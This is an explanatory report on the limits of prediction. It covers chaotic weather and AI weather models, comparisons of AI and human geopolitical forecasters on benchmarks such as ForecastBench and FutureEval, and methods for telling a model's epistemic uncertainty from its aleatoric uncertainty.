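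The same work also included an AI model trained to predict earlier weather. Its predictions were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching model that ran forwards. Friction and mixing erase information about the past, so solutions to physics-based equations grow without bound when run in reverse. The AI model had evidently learned a smoother version of the atmosphere than the real one.

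Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the AI models may show no butterfly effect because small-scale errors hardly affect the large patterns. If so, the AI models are right and the physics-based ones are too sensitive. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more, and their view is supported by the fact that some AI results depend on the type of processor. But ICON's limit of 12 to 13 days is also a property of a model, and nobody can test it by rerunning the real atmosphere with a small change.

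### When models predict reality better than themselves

A model can also make the world look less predictable than it is. Seasonal forecasters run a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions and average the results. Averaging cancels most of the chance variation and leaves the signal, the part that the starting conditions determine. If the model were realistic, the average would predict the real season about as well as it predicts any single run.

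The average of many runs of a climate model often predicts real winters around the North Atlantic better than it predicts the model's own single runs. Adam Scaife and Doug Smith reviewed the evidence in *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (2018). Suppose the average has a correlation of 0.6 with the real winters but only 0.2 with single runs. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that the signal explains, which is 36% in reality and 4% in the model. Someone who estimated the limit of predictability by testing the average against the model's own runs would put the highest achievable R² at 0.04, even though the existing forecasts could already reach 0.36 after rescaling.

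The paradox arises because the model gets the direction of the signal right but makes the signal too weak, so an average of a few runs shows only a small part of the model's skill. In this example, a single run would have a correlation of 0.12 with reality, an average of 24 runs would reach 0.42, and an average of 100 would reach 0.54. A forecaster who could run the model only a few times might conclude that winters are unpredictable.

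The small number of winters limits the evidence. With 20 winters, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% range from about 0.2 to 0.8, so a single result like this could be luck. Finding the paradox in several climate models adds less support than it seems to if they all forecast the same winters, because the same luck would affect all their results.

Comparing the differences between a model's runs with its actual errors is still a useful check. If the errors are much larger than the differences, the model has faults, or forecasters have underestimated the error in its starting state. If the errors are smaller, the spread between runs overstates the uncertainty. The check can show that the model's estimate of the floor is wrong, but it doesn't measure the floor directly.

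### Limits that turned out to be in the model

Hurricane forecasts improved slowly for decades. Zhang and colleagues report that track forecasts gained almost a day of lead time per decade, and that the average five-day error for Atlantic storms in 2016 was smaller than the two-day error in 1990. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

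Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), compared the model's forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones up to 6 September of that year's season. The model's track forecasts were up to 30% better at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. The comparison covers only part of one season. But storms had not become less chaotic, so at least some of the earlier error was avoidable, and the best forecasts of a few years ago had not reached the limit of predictability.

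Standard chaotic systems allow a cleaner test because researchers know their exact equations. William Gilpin, in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023), compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems. The best were large, general-purpose learning methods, some of which stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Among these long forecasts, accuracy no longer correlated with λ, which suggests that it depended more on how well a method had learned the system's rules than on how chaotic the system was.

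Chaos still limits machine learning forecasts. Over 24 Lyapunov times a small error grows about 26 billion-fold, so a forecast that long needs a starting state known to ten digits or so, which simulated records can supply but instruments can't. For a real system measured to within 1%, with a tolerable error of 30%, the formula gives a horizon of 3.4 Lyapunov times, even if the system's rules are known perfectly. Gilpin also found that when data were scarce, methods with some physics built in kept an advantage.

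### What stays predictable past the horizon

Beyond the horizon, a single detailed forecast is less accurate on average than forecasting the long-term average. If the weather varies around its average with variance s², forecasting the average has an expected squared error of s². A detailed forecast that looks realistic but is unrelated to the actual weather has an expected squared error of 2s², because its own variance adds to that of the weather. Its root-mean-square error is therefore about 41% larger.

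In *ChaosBench* (Nathaniel, Qu and colleagues, 2024), most single forecasts from four national weather centres were worse than the long-run average beyond about 15 days, and so were those of several AI models. For temperatures about a kilometre and a half up, forecasting the average gave a typical error of 3.39 degrees at 44 days. A realistic but unrelated map should be off by √2 times as much, or about 4.8 degrees. Two AI models from 2023, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, were both off by nearly 5.9, so they had faults beyond the loss of information to chaos. ClimaX, a model that forecast day 44 in one step, stayed near the average and was off by 3.56.

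Averaging many forecasts avoids most of this penalty, because the average returns towards normal as the runs diverge. The spread between the runs also gives a range of likely outcomes. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier work in which such averages kept some skill for about 23 days.

Averages over longer periods can be predictable when single days are not. Suppose a warm or cool ocean shifts a region's temperature by about 1 degree, while passing weather shifts it by about 4 degrees in spells of five days. A forecaster who knows the state of the ocean can explain 6% of the variation in a single day's temperature, 27% of the variation in monthly averages and 53% of the variation in three-month averages. The ocean's effect persists while the passing weather cancels out. (This is one reason why the entropy-based forecastability described earlier can rise again at longer times ahead.)

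Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained an AI model to predict only the slowly varying components of the weather and ignore the fine detail. Its skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an existing AI model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a second model on it to make long-range forecasts in a single step. After adjustment to real conditions, that model also had skill comparable to ECMWF's system. Part of the apparent gap in predictability between weather forecasts and seasonal ones was therefore due to a shortage of training data and a poor choice of what to predict.

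A model's long-run averages need checking as well. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted into unrealistic weather, and some lost the seasons. By contrast, Yuanzhao Zhang and Gilpin found in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) that large pretrained forecasting models often reproduced a chaotic system's overall shape and statistics even after their step-by-step forecasts had failed. A model can be accurate in the short term and wrong about long-run statistics, or the reverse, so a good five-day score doesn't show that it can estimate next year's risk of drought.

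Knowing the risk of an event is often enough to make a decision. Suppose that storms cause the sand surges from the earlier pump example, which hit half the gritty-water sites each year, or about 1.3% a week. Even with a better weather model, nobody can predict in January which sites will have a surge in August. But the utility can still use the yearly risk to work out how many spare pumps to buy, and this kind of hedging works however far ahead it plans. Once a storm is within the prediction horizon, a good forecast can raise the estimated risk above 1.3% for the sites in its path, and the utility can switch those pumps off before the sand arrives.

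## Whether forecasts of world events are near their limit

We have no equations for an election and can't rerun one from a slightly different start, so evidence about how predictable such events are comes mostly from comparing forecasters with one another. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the lowest achievable error. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly matched the best human ones. That is consistent with the prediction, but also with AI improving steadily and happening to pass the human level now.

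### The prediction, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Human limits such as slowness matter little in most real-world thinking tasks. Chess is an exception.
2. Geopolitical events are partly random, so even the best possible forecasts of them have a high error.
3. Trained people are already close to that error, particularly in teams and with simple automated tools.
4. AI therefore has little room to do better.

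The argument depends mostly on its third step. Given the same information, AI can beat people by at most their model error. If trained people score 0.21 on a set of questions and the floor is 0.20, the most AI can gain is 0.01. If they score 0.30 with the same floor, AI could remove a third of the error. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* supports the second step by pointing out that governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. This is a good reason to expect a high floor, but it doesn't show how far above the floor people score.

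The first step looks the most doubtful. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A faster reader can gather more information before the deadline, so its error floor may be lower. It could therefore outperform people even if they make the best possible forecasts from everything they have time to read.

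Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say how big a lead would be meaningful for their prediction, and they admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about future values in public data, such as share prices. Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where many people bet on or forecast the same event. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who answered one round of questions in July 2024.

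*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 on a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone.

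The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest between people and AI systems, known as bots. A July 2026 essay on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, says it has about fifty questions, such as who would win an election in Nepal. People took the top two places that spring, ahead of Preseen's bot, and forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning in summer at only 15%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that a bot had won for the first time. Winning over fifty questions takes a lot of luck, so a group with many strong entrants is more likely to produce the winner. On 20 August bots held five of the top ten places. If those ten forecasters had been equally good, a bot would have had an even chance of finishing first among them.

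Metaculus also runs FutureEval, the most careful of the three comparisons. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 questions about events in the next few months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then compared the combined forecast of those bots with that of the Pros on the 99 shared questions. Choosing the bots by their results on the 99 would have favored bots that got lucky on those questions.

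On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score compares the probability the bots gave to what actually happened with the probability the Pros gave it. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros'. A score of zero means the bots and Pros were equally accurate. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 49% instead of 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26, which corresponds to 59.8% instead of 60%.

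| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first five intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The Pros have finished ahead every time, but chance could easily explain their lead in the last two seasons.

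### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, objected to the ForecastBench announcement in *Not So Fast* (July 2026). It complains that the human score dates from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company objects to the questions too. For example, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record counts as a market question, but answering it mainly requires looking up climate data.

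The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded part of this in its announcement, warning that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and that the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than beating them. It also planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. Alexander's survey of the field on 19 November still relied on the July announcement for its ForecastBench evidence. Good Judgment expects a new round to update the comparison but leave its design flaws in place.

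Because the superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, ForecastBench scores each against the market's forecast of the same events. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 market questions, against 0.100 for the market (lower is better), an edge of 0.017. The AI system Cassi had an edge of 0.022 on the questions it answered. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' mix of easy and hard questions had distorted their score, and found an effect of only 0.0006.

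That check can't show whether markets have become harder to beat since 2024. They may have, because bots now trade on them. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If such trading has made prices more accurate, beating the market by the same margin takes more skill today, and the comparison understates how much AI has improved.

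Another objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did clearly worse than the market and none did clearly better, after allowing for the number of tests.

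The test is slightly harsher than it sounds because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the one in the prompt and had a Brier score 0.008 lower. The institute defends this choice by arguing that systems with search tools can be expected to keep up with the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the more recent price when each is tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers those tests fair because other people had singled out both beforehand. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and some of them relied on it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters therefore each made a small improvement on the same price, so their scores would be close whether or not that price is near the floor.

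Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The system cited market prices as a main source in its explanations. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, for example by giving a September 2025 cut a 100% probability while the market stayed in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 on one decision, and the test covers little more than a dozen meetings.

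The most serious problem is the error margins. Dominus's intervals imply that Cassi's true edge over the market could be anywhere from 0.020 smaller to 0.029 larger than the superforecasters' edge. A lead of 0.029 would be about a third of the superforecasters' total error, so the data can't rule out a lead that Narayanan and Kapoor would have to call meaningful.

FutureEval is better evidence of parity because it has a current human benchmark and doesn't need market prices to link two sets of questions. In July, Good Judgment cited it as proof that people led by a large margin. Less than six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result. But FutureEval's questions all resolve within months. AI also seems weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts at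 the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these.

### What equal scores can mean

An AI that is still improving has to match the human score before passing it, so matching it doesn't establish that forecasts are near their limit. The bots gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, or roughly two a month. Over the next four months they gained one point, compared with the eight they would have gained at the earlier pace. This looks like a plateau, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 8, so a continued rise at the old pace is at the edge of what the data allow. The bots' scores had also failed to improve for a year before the 19-point gain, so that earlier plateau was not a limit.

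Disagreement between forecasters is more informative than their average scores. Two forecasters who have the same information and have both reached the floor give each event its true probability, so they agree on every question. If they give different probabilities q₁ and q₂, the average of the two forecasts has a Brier score below the mean of their separate scores by exactly

(q₁ − q₂)² / 4,

whatever happens. For forecasts of 50% and 70% that is 0.01, and at least that much of their average error was avoidable by pooling what they knew.

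The FutureEval intervals allow a rough estimate of the disagreement. In the second quarter of 2025, head-to-head scores varied from question to question by about 42 points, which is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and 40%. By spring 2026 the variation was about 18 points, or the difference between 60% and 50%. The bots' forecasts had therefore become much more like the Pros', question by question. A disagreement of that size implies only about 0.0025 of avoidable Brier error. (The estimate is crude, because it treats every question as yes-or-no and a few large disagreements could account for much of the variation.)

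Forecasters may agree closely because they have all reached the lowest achievable error, but they will also agree, as the Fragile Families entries did, if they read the same news and miss the same things. When Alexander asked about the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, two AI systems estimated 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether they agreed because the evidence is clear or because they reason alike.

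Models can also stop improving well before they reach any limit on how predictable events are. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, with no search and no other context. On questions resolved after mid-2025, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. Newer versions and more expensive ones did no better. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.62 on these questions, compared with 0.42 on older ones. Because the models couldn't read the news, these results don't show that the questions were nearly unpredictable.

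AI may also be improving the human scores. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros do too, the gap between them and AI could stay near zero while both improve. The prediction lets people use simple automated tools, but a language model that does a week's research in half an hour is more than that.

### Forecasts of AI progress

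If people and AI systems share a blind spot, both should keep making the same mistake. AI progress is the best-documented candidate. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was made with AI and followed in November.

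This miss proves little by itself, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Suppose that when these forecasters give an AI event a 5% chance, it actually happens 30% of the time. The miss would then be six times as likely, so someone who had given this possibility a 20% chance should now give it 60%. Even 60% is too high if people discuss this question only because the answer was surprising.

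A run of similar misses is stronger evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts made since late 2024 with what happened:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
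| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

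Like the 100 pumps that shared an uncertain survival rate, the four misses aren't independent, because they all depend on the speed of AI progress. They were all in the same direction, and a single mistake about that speed may explain them all.

Part of that mistake was avoidable. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. That may have been reasonable given the evidence available. But he also overlooked that when scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone with the same data could have got this right, so it was model error. Assuming that growth will always continue would not fix the problem, because the more capable models in ForecastBench-Sim went wrong by assuming this.

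Missing information may explain some of the rest. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. If they had seen results that outsiders had not, outsiders could not have matched them through better reasoning alone.

The record on AI progress shows that the best human and AI forecasters can agree and still make avoidable errors. It doesn't show that AI will overtake people, because the AI systems made the same mistake and because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics. Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasts of AI progress have a special problem.

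### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters with equal scores may have different faults, which affects how much each can still improve. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) proposes a way to separate these faults, using forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes. Noise is the variation unrelated to the outcomes, such as when a forecaster would give a different answer on another day.

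Their BIN model treats each outcome as depending on a hidden quantity and estimates how much of it the forecasters' judgments capture. A simplified version applies to the Brier score:

expected score = base-rate score − information + noise + bias².

Here, information is the variance the forecasts would have without bias or noise, assuming they would then be calibrated. Noise is the variance of their random part. For the utility's pumps, forecasts that use the water reports well have a variance of 0.04, which lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.17. Rating every pump 10 percentage points too low adds 0.01 in bias. If the forecasts also move up or down by 10 points at random, noise adds another 0.01, and the score is 0.19.

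Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and selecting the most talented forecasters all helped largely by reducing noise. But noise can't fall below zero, and averaging several forecasters' predictions removes much of it. AI's gains should therefore end soon if it caught up with people by being more consistent. If it did so by finding facts that people miss, it could keep improving until its error was as low as possible given everything it can read before the forecast is due.

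In FutureEval's spring 2026 results, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, yet the Pro and bot teams were almost level, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. One would expect this if individual bots were noisier than individual Pros, because combining forecasts averages out noise. But it also pools information, and the team scores can't separate the two effects, though fitting the BIN model to the individual forecasts might.

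Combining forecasts also has limits. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 because most of them were much weaker than the top ten. A larger team wouldn't have corrected the forecasts of AI progress that were too low, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share.

### Results that would count for or against a limit

For a clear test, both sides need to agree on a margin in advance. If scores vary as they did in spring 2026, about 100 shared questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of five points. Detecting a two-point lead with the same probability would take about 650 questions, or six to seven seasons. To settle the question about calibration, the organisers could first correct the Pros' forecasts using their past record. If the bots still won, their lead would come from something other than calibration.

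If bots repeatedly beat Pros by more than the agreed margin on geopolitical questions, with both forecasting at the same time, that would be strong evidence against a limit near human level. So would an AI system clearly beating up-to-date market prices over several hundred questions. If an average of the Pros' and bots' forecasts clearly beat both teams, that would show that neither had reached the lowest possible error, although it wouldn't show which was closer.

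The evidence for a limit would be stronger if results stayed near zero, with narrow intervals, for several more seasons while the same models kept improving at other work. It would be much stronger if some of the Pros also kept up without using AI. If forecasts are near their limit, giving the bots new sources of information should also make little difference. Even if all this happened, the conclusion would apply only to the kinds of questions tested and the information forecasters can get today.

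The institute's new superforecaster round will help most if the people and the AI systems answer the same questions on the same day. The autumn Metaculus Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027, will help less, because another bot victory on about fifty questions would be unsurprising on either view. In July 2026 Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The answer will take longer than that if the true lead stays below two points.

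## Asking the model which kind of uncertainty it has

Asking the model would be much quicker than comparing forecasters, which takes hundreds of questions and months of waiting for outcomes. Suppose the utility's model gives a repaired pump a 50% chance of lasting the year. The pump may stand in gritty water, where nobody could make a better prediction, or the model may have learned nothing about that kind of pump.

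Researchers have tried several ways of getting a model to tell whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. These methods are fairly good at detecting ignorance that makes the model's forecasts inconsistent, but much worse at confirming that nothing more could be known.

### Why one probability can't carry the answer

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of forecasting a coin flip. A forecast of 50% heads is exactly right for a fair coin. It is also the best forecast for a weighted coin if the forecaster doesn't know which way it is weighted, so nobody can tell from the forecast alone which coin it describes.

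Asking for a second number, such as a margin of error around the probability, doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compares two beliefs about an event's probability that both average 60%, one with a margin of about 7 percentage points and the other with a margin of 20. Both lead to a forecast of 60%, so they get the same score as each other whether or not the event happens. Training on one outcome per question therefore can't teach a model which margin to report.

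Some methods train a model to output a "second-order" distribution, which spreads belief over the possible probabilities instead of over the outcomes. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes the basic idea as learning this distribution by minimising a loss, just as ordinary models learn to forecast outcomes. According to Johnson and colleagues, Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 and 2023 that many of these methods give a model no incentive to report its uncertainty faithfully.

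The reports can be badly wrong. Johnson and colleagues tested one such method, evidential deep learning, on the small pictures, each labelled by about 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The method estimated its squared error at 0.053, but the actual figure was 0.430. In a simpler test with artificial data, it made the opposite mistake and reported high uncertainty where its forecasts were good.

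### Splitting the uncertainty of several models

The standard method compares several forecasts of the same event. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a forecast p is −p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. Entropy is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and 0 for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

1. Train the same kind of model several times, usually from different random starting points, and collect a forecast from each.
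2. Average the forecasts and calculate the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
3. Calculate the entropy of each forecast separately, then average those entropies. This is the estimate of the aleatoric part.
4. Subtract the average entropy from the total. The difference, a form of mutual information, is the estimate of the epistemic part.

With two models, the arithmetic looks like this:

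| Forecasts | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares this with consulting several doctors. They may all say the case is too unclear to diagnose, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict one another. Averaging their opinions gives the same uncertainty either way, but a patient with contradictory diagnoses has a good reason to ask for another test.

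The size of the epistemic part depends partly on the models' training. Models that each learn from a different random sample of the data tend to disagree more than models that all learn from the whole set. Heiss and colleagues point out that settings such as the learning rate also affect disagreement, though people usually choose them for other reasons. Their remedy adds two adjustable constants, one that makes every model's forecasts more or less extreme and another that stretches or shrinks the differences between models. They choose the pair that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out cases. On text-classification tasks, this improved the score by up to 15% compared with existing methods. But if all the models make the same forecast, the method has no differences to stretch, so it can't detect ignorance that they share.

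With language models, people often skip the extra training and ask one model the same question many times. Each answer then needs to be a probability. If the model instead answers "yes" five times and "no" five times, each answer has zero entropy, so the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, even when the question is about a fair coin.

### When ignorance looks like chance

Suppose the utility trains five models on files that include the water reports only as scanned pages, which none of the models can read. All five learn the base rate and forecast 70% for every pump. The formula then gives 0.88 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that could read the reports would reduce the average uncertainty to 0.73 bits, so 0.15 bits of the uncertainty classed as aleatoric came from the models' inability to read them.

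If the reports were not in the files, the correct figure for epistemic uncertainty would be zero, because no model could do better with the same files. But that figure wouldn't help a manager decide whether to buy water reports.

Johnson and colleagues measured how far agreement among networks can mislead when they share a blind spot. They trained eight networks on the labelled pictures and used the variance among their forecasts to estimate squared error. The estimate was 0.014 and the actual error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding extra classes. The actual error rose to 0.148, but the estimate stayed at 0.014 because all eight networks failed in much the same way.

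The split can also go wrong when models have very little data, even if they don't share a mistake. A model with no data on a certain type of pump might assign equal probability to every survival rate from 0% to 100%. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over all those rates is 0.72 bits, so the formula attributes nearly three-quarters of the uncertainty to chance. But the model has no evidence that chance plays any part, since every pump of that type might survive.

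*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains this by treating both parts as estimates based on the model's current beliefs. The average entropy estimates how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and that estimate may be poor when the model has seen little data. In some published experiments, assuming that more data could remove all the uncertainty would have been more accurate. The epistemic part is still useful for choosing which cases to study next. Models often learn faster when data is collected where the epistemic part is highest than where total uncertainty is highest, apparently because the epistemic part tracks what the model will learn from the next few cases better than what it could learn eventually.

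So disagreement between models, as between human forecasters, is better evidence than agreement, which may only mean that they are missing the same thing.

### How well the two estimates separate

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the two parts measure different things. They rebuilt 19 methods for estimating uncertainty and tried them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a smaller set of pictures. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of forecasts, so the entropy formula applies to them. For all twelve, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. The two estimates ranked the images in a similar order, so a user would have learned little from having both.

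Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, so models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's ordinary uncertainty and a measure of how far a photograph lay from the training photographs in the network's internal representation.

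That pair is promising but far from a finished tool. The distance measure was the best of all the methods at spotting artificially corrupted photographs, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, following its developers' recipe. Its advantage disappeared when the severity changed. The benchmark also compared each method's aleatoric estimates with how much human labellers disagreed about a photograph, and almost all the methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46.

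A seller's figure for epistemic uncertainty may also mean something different from what the buyer expects. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collected seven definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty, several of which contradict one another. In their example, a model has ruled out every probability for an event except 0% and 100%. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would call it as high as possible, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain would call it close to zero. A third group measures how far a case lies from the training data, so its answer would depend on the data.

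People also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. When someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some of the error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because more data won't remove it. Others, like this report, call it epistemic because a curved model would. A buyer who is told the error is aleatoric might stop looking for a better model.

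Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is even less suitable for conversations with a language model, since what counts as reducible can change from one message to the next. If a manager asks whether "the pump" will last, the model can't know which pump or what period the manager means, and that uncertainty is irreducible only until the model asks. They would like models to ask such questions and explain what is missing, instead of attaching a number for each kind of uncertainty to an answer. They accept that the numbers remain useful for more structured tasks, and forecasting whether a named pump will last a year is such a task.

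### Looking inside a language model

A sentence can be hard for a language model to predict even when nothing in the world is uncertain. For example, "Vänern is" has many right continuations, while "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state differs between these two situations in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024).

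In one study, researchers had no true probabilities to check against, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. When a small model was unsure of the next piece of text and the large model was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. When both were unsure, they counted it as roughly aleatoric. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the kind of uncertainty without access to the large model.

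The probe reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles when the small model was a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The small model's entropy alone reached only 0.54 on the same cases. The probe was trained on Wikipedia but still reached 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings, and online questions and answers. With Pythia, another model family, the AUC fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

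Those figures come from an easier version of the task, which left out cases where the large model was only moderately confident. One probe's accuracy dropped from about 85% to 75% when those cases were included. The large model is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. If both models lack a fact, the method mislabels the small model's missing knowledge as unpredictability in the task, and the probe learns from that wrong label.

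Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a larger model nor any training. They put a possible continuation in front of the model, repeated the original text, and checked whether the model copied the suggestion. The model should copy it readily if it lacks the relevant fact, but not if it has learned that many continuations are good. This worked moderately well in the LLaMA models, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71, but in Pythia the AUCs were only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than using the model's entropy.

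These models are several generations old, so the numbers are a poor guide to how well such methods would work on current models. The tests also concern predicting the next piece of text, which is different from forecasting an event. A model might assign a high probability to "70%" as the next words without a good basis for that figure.

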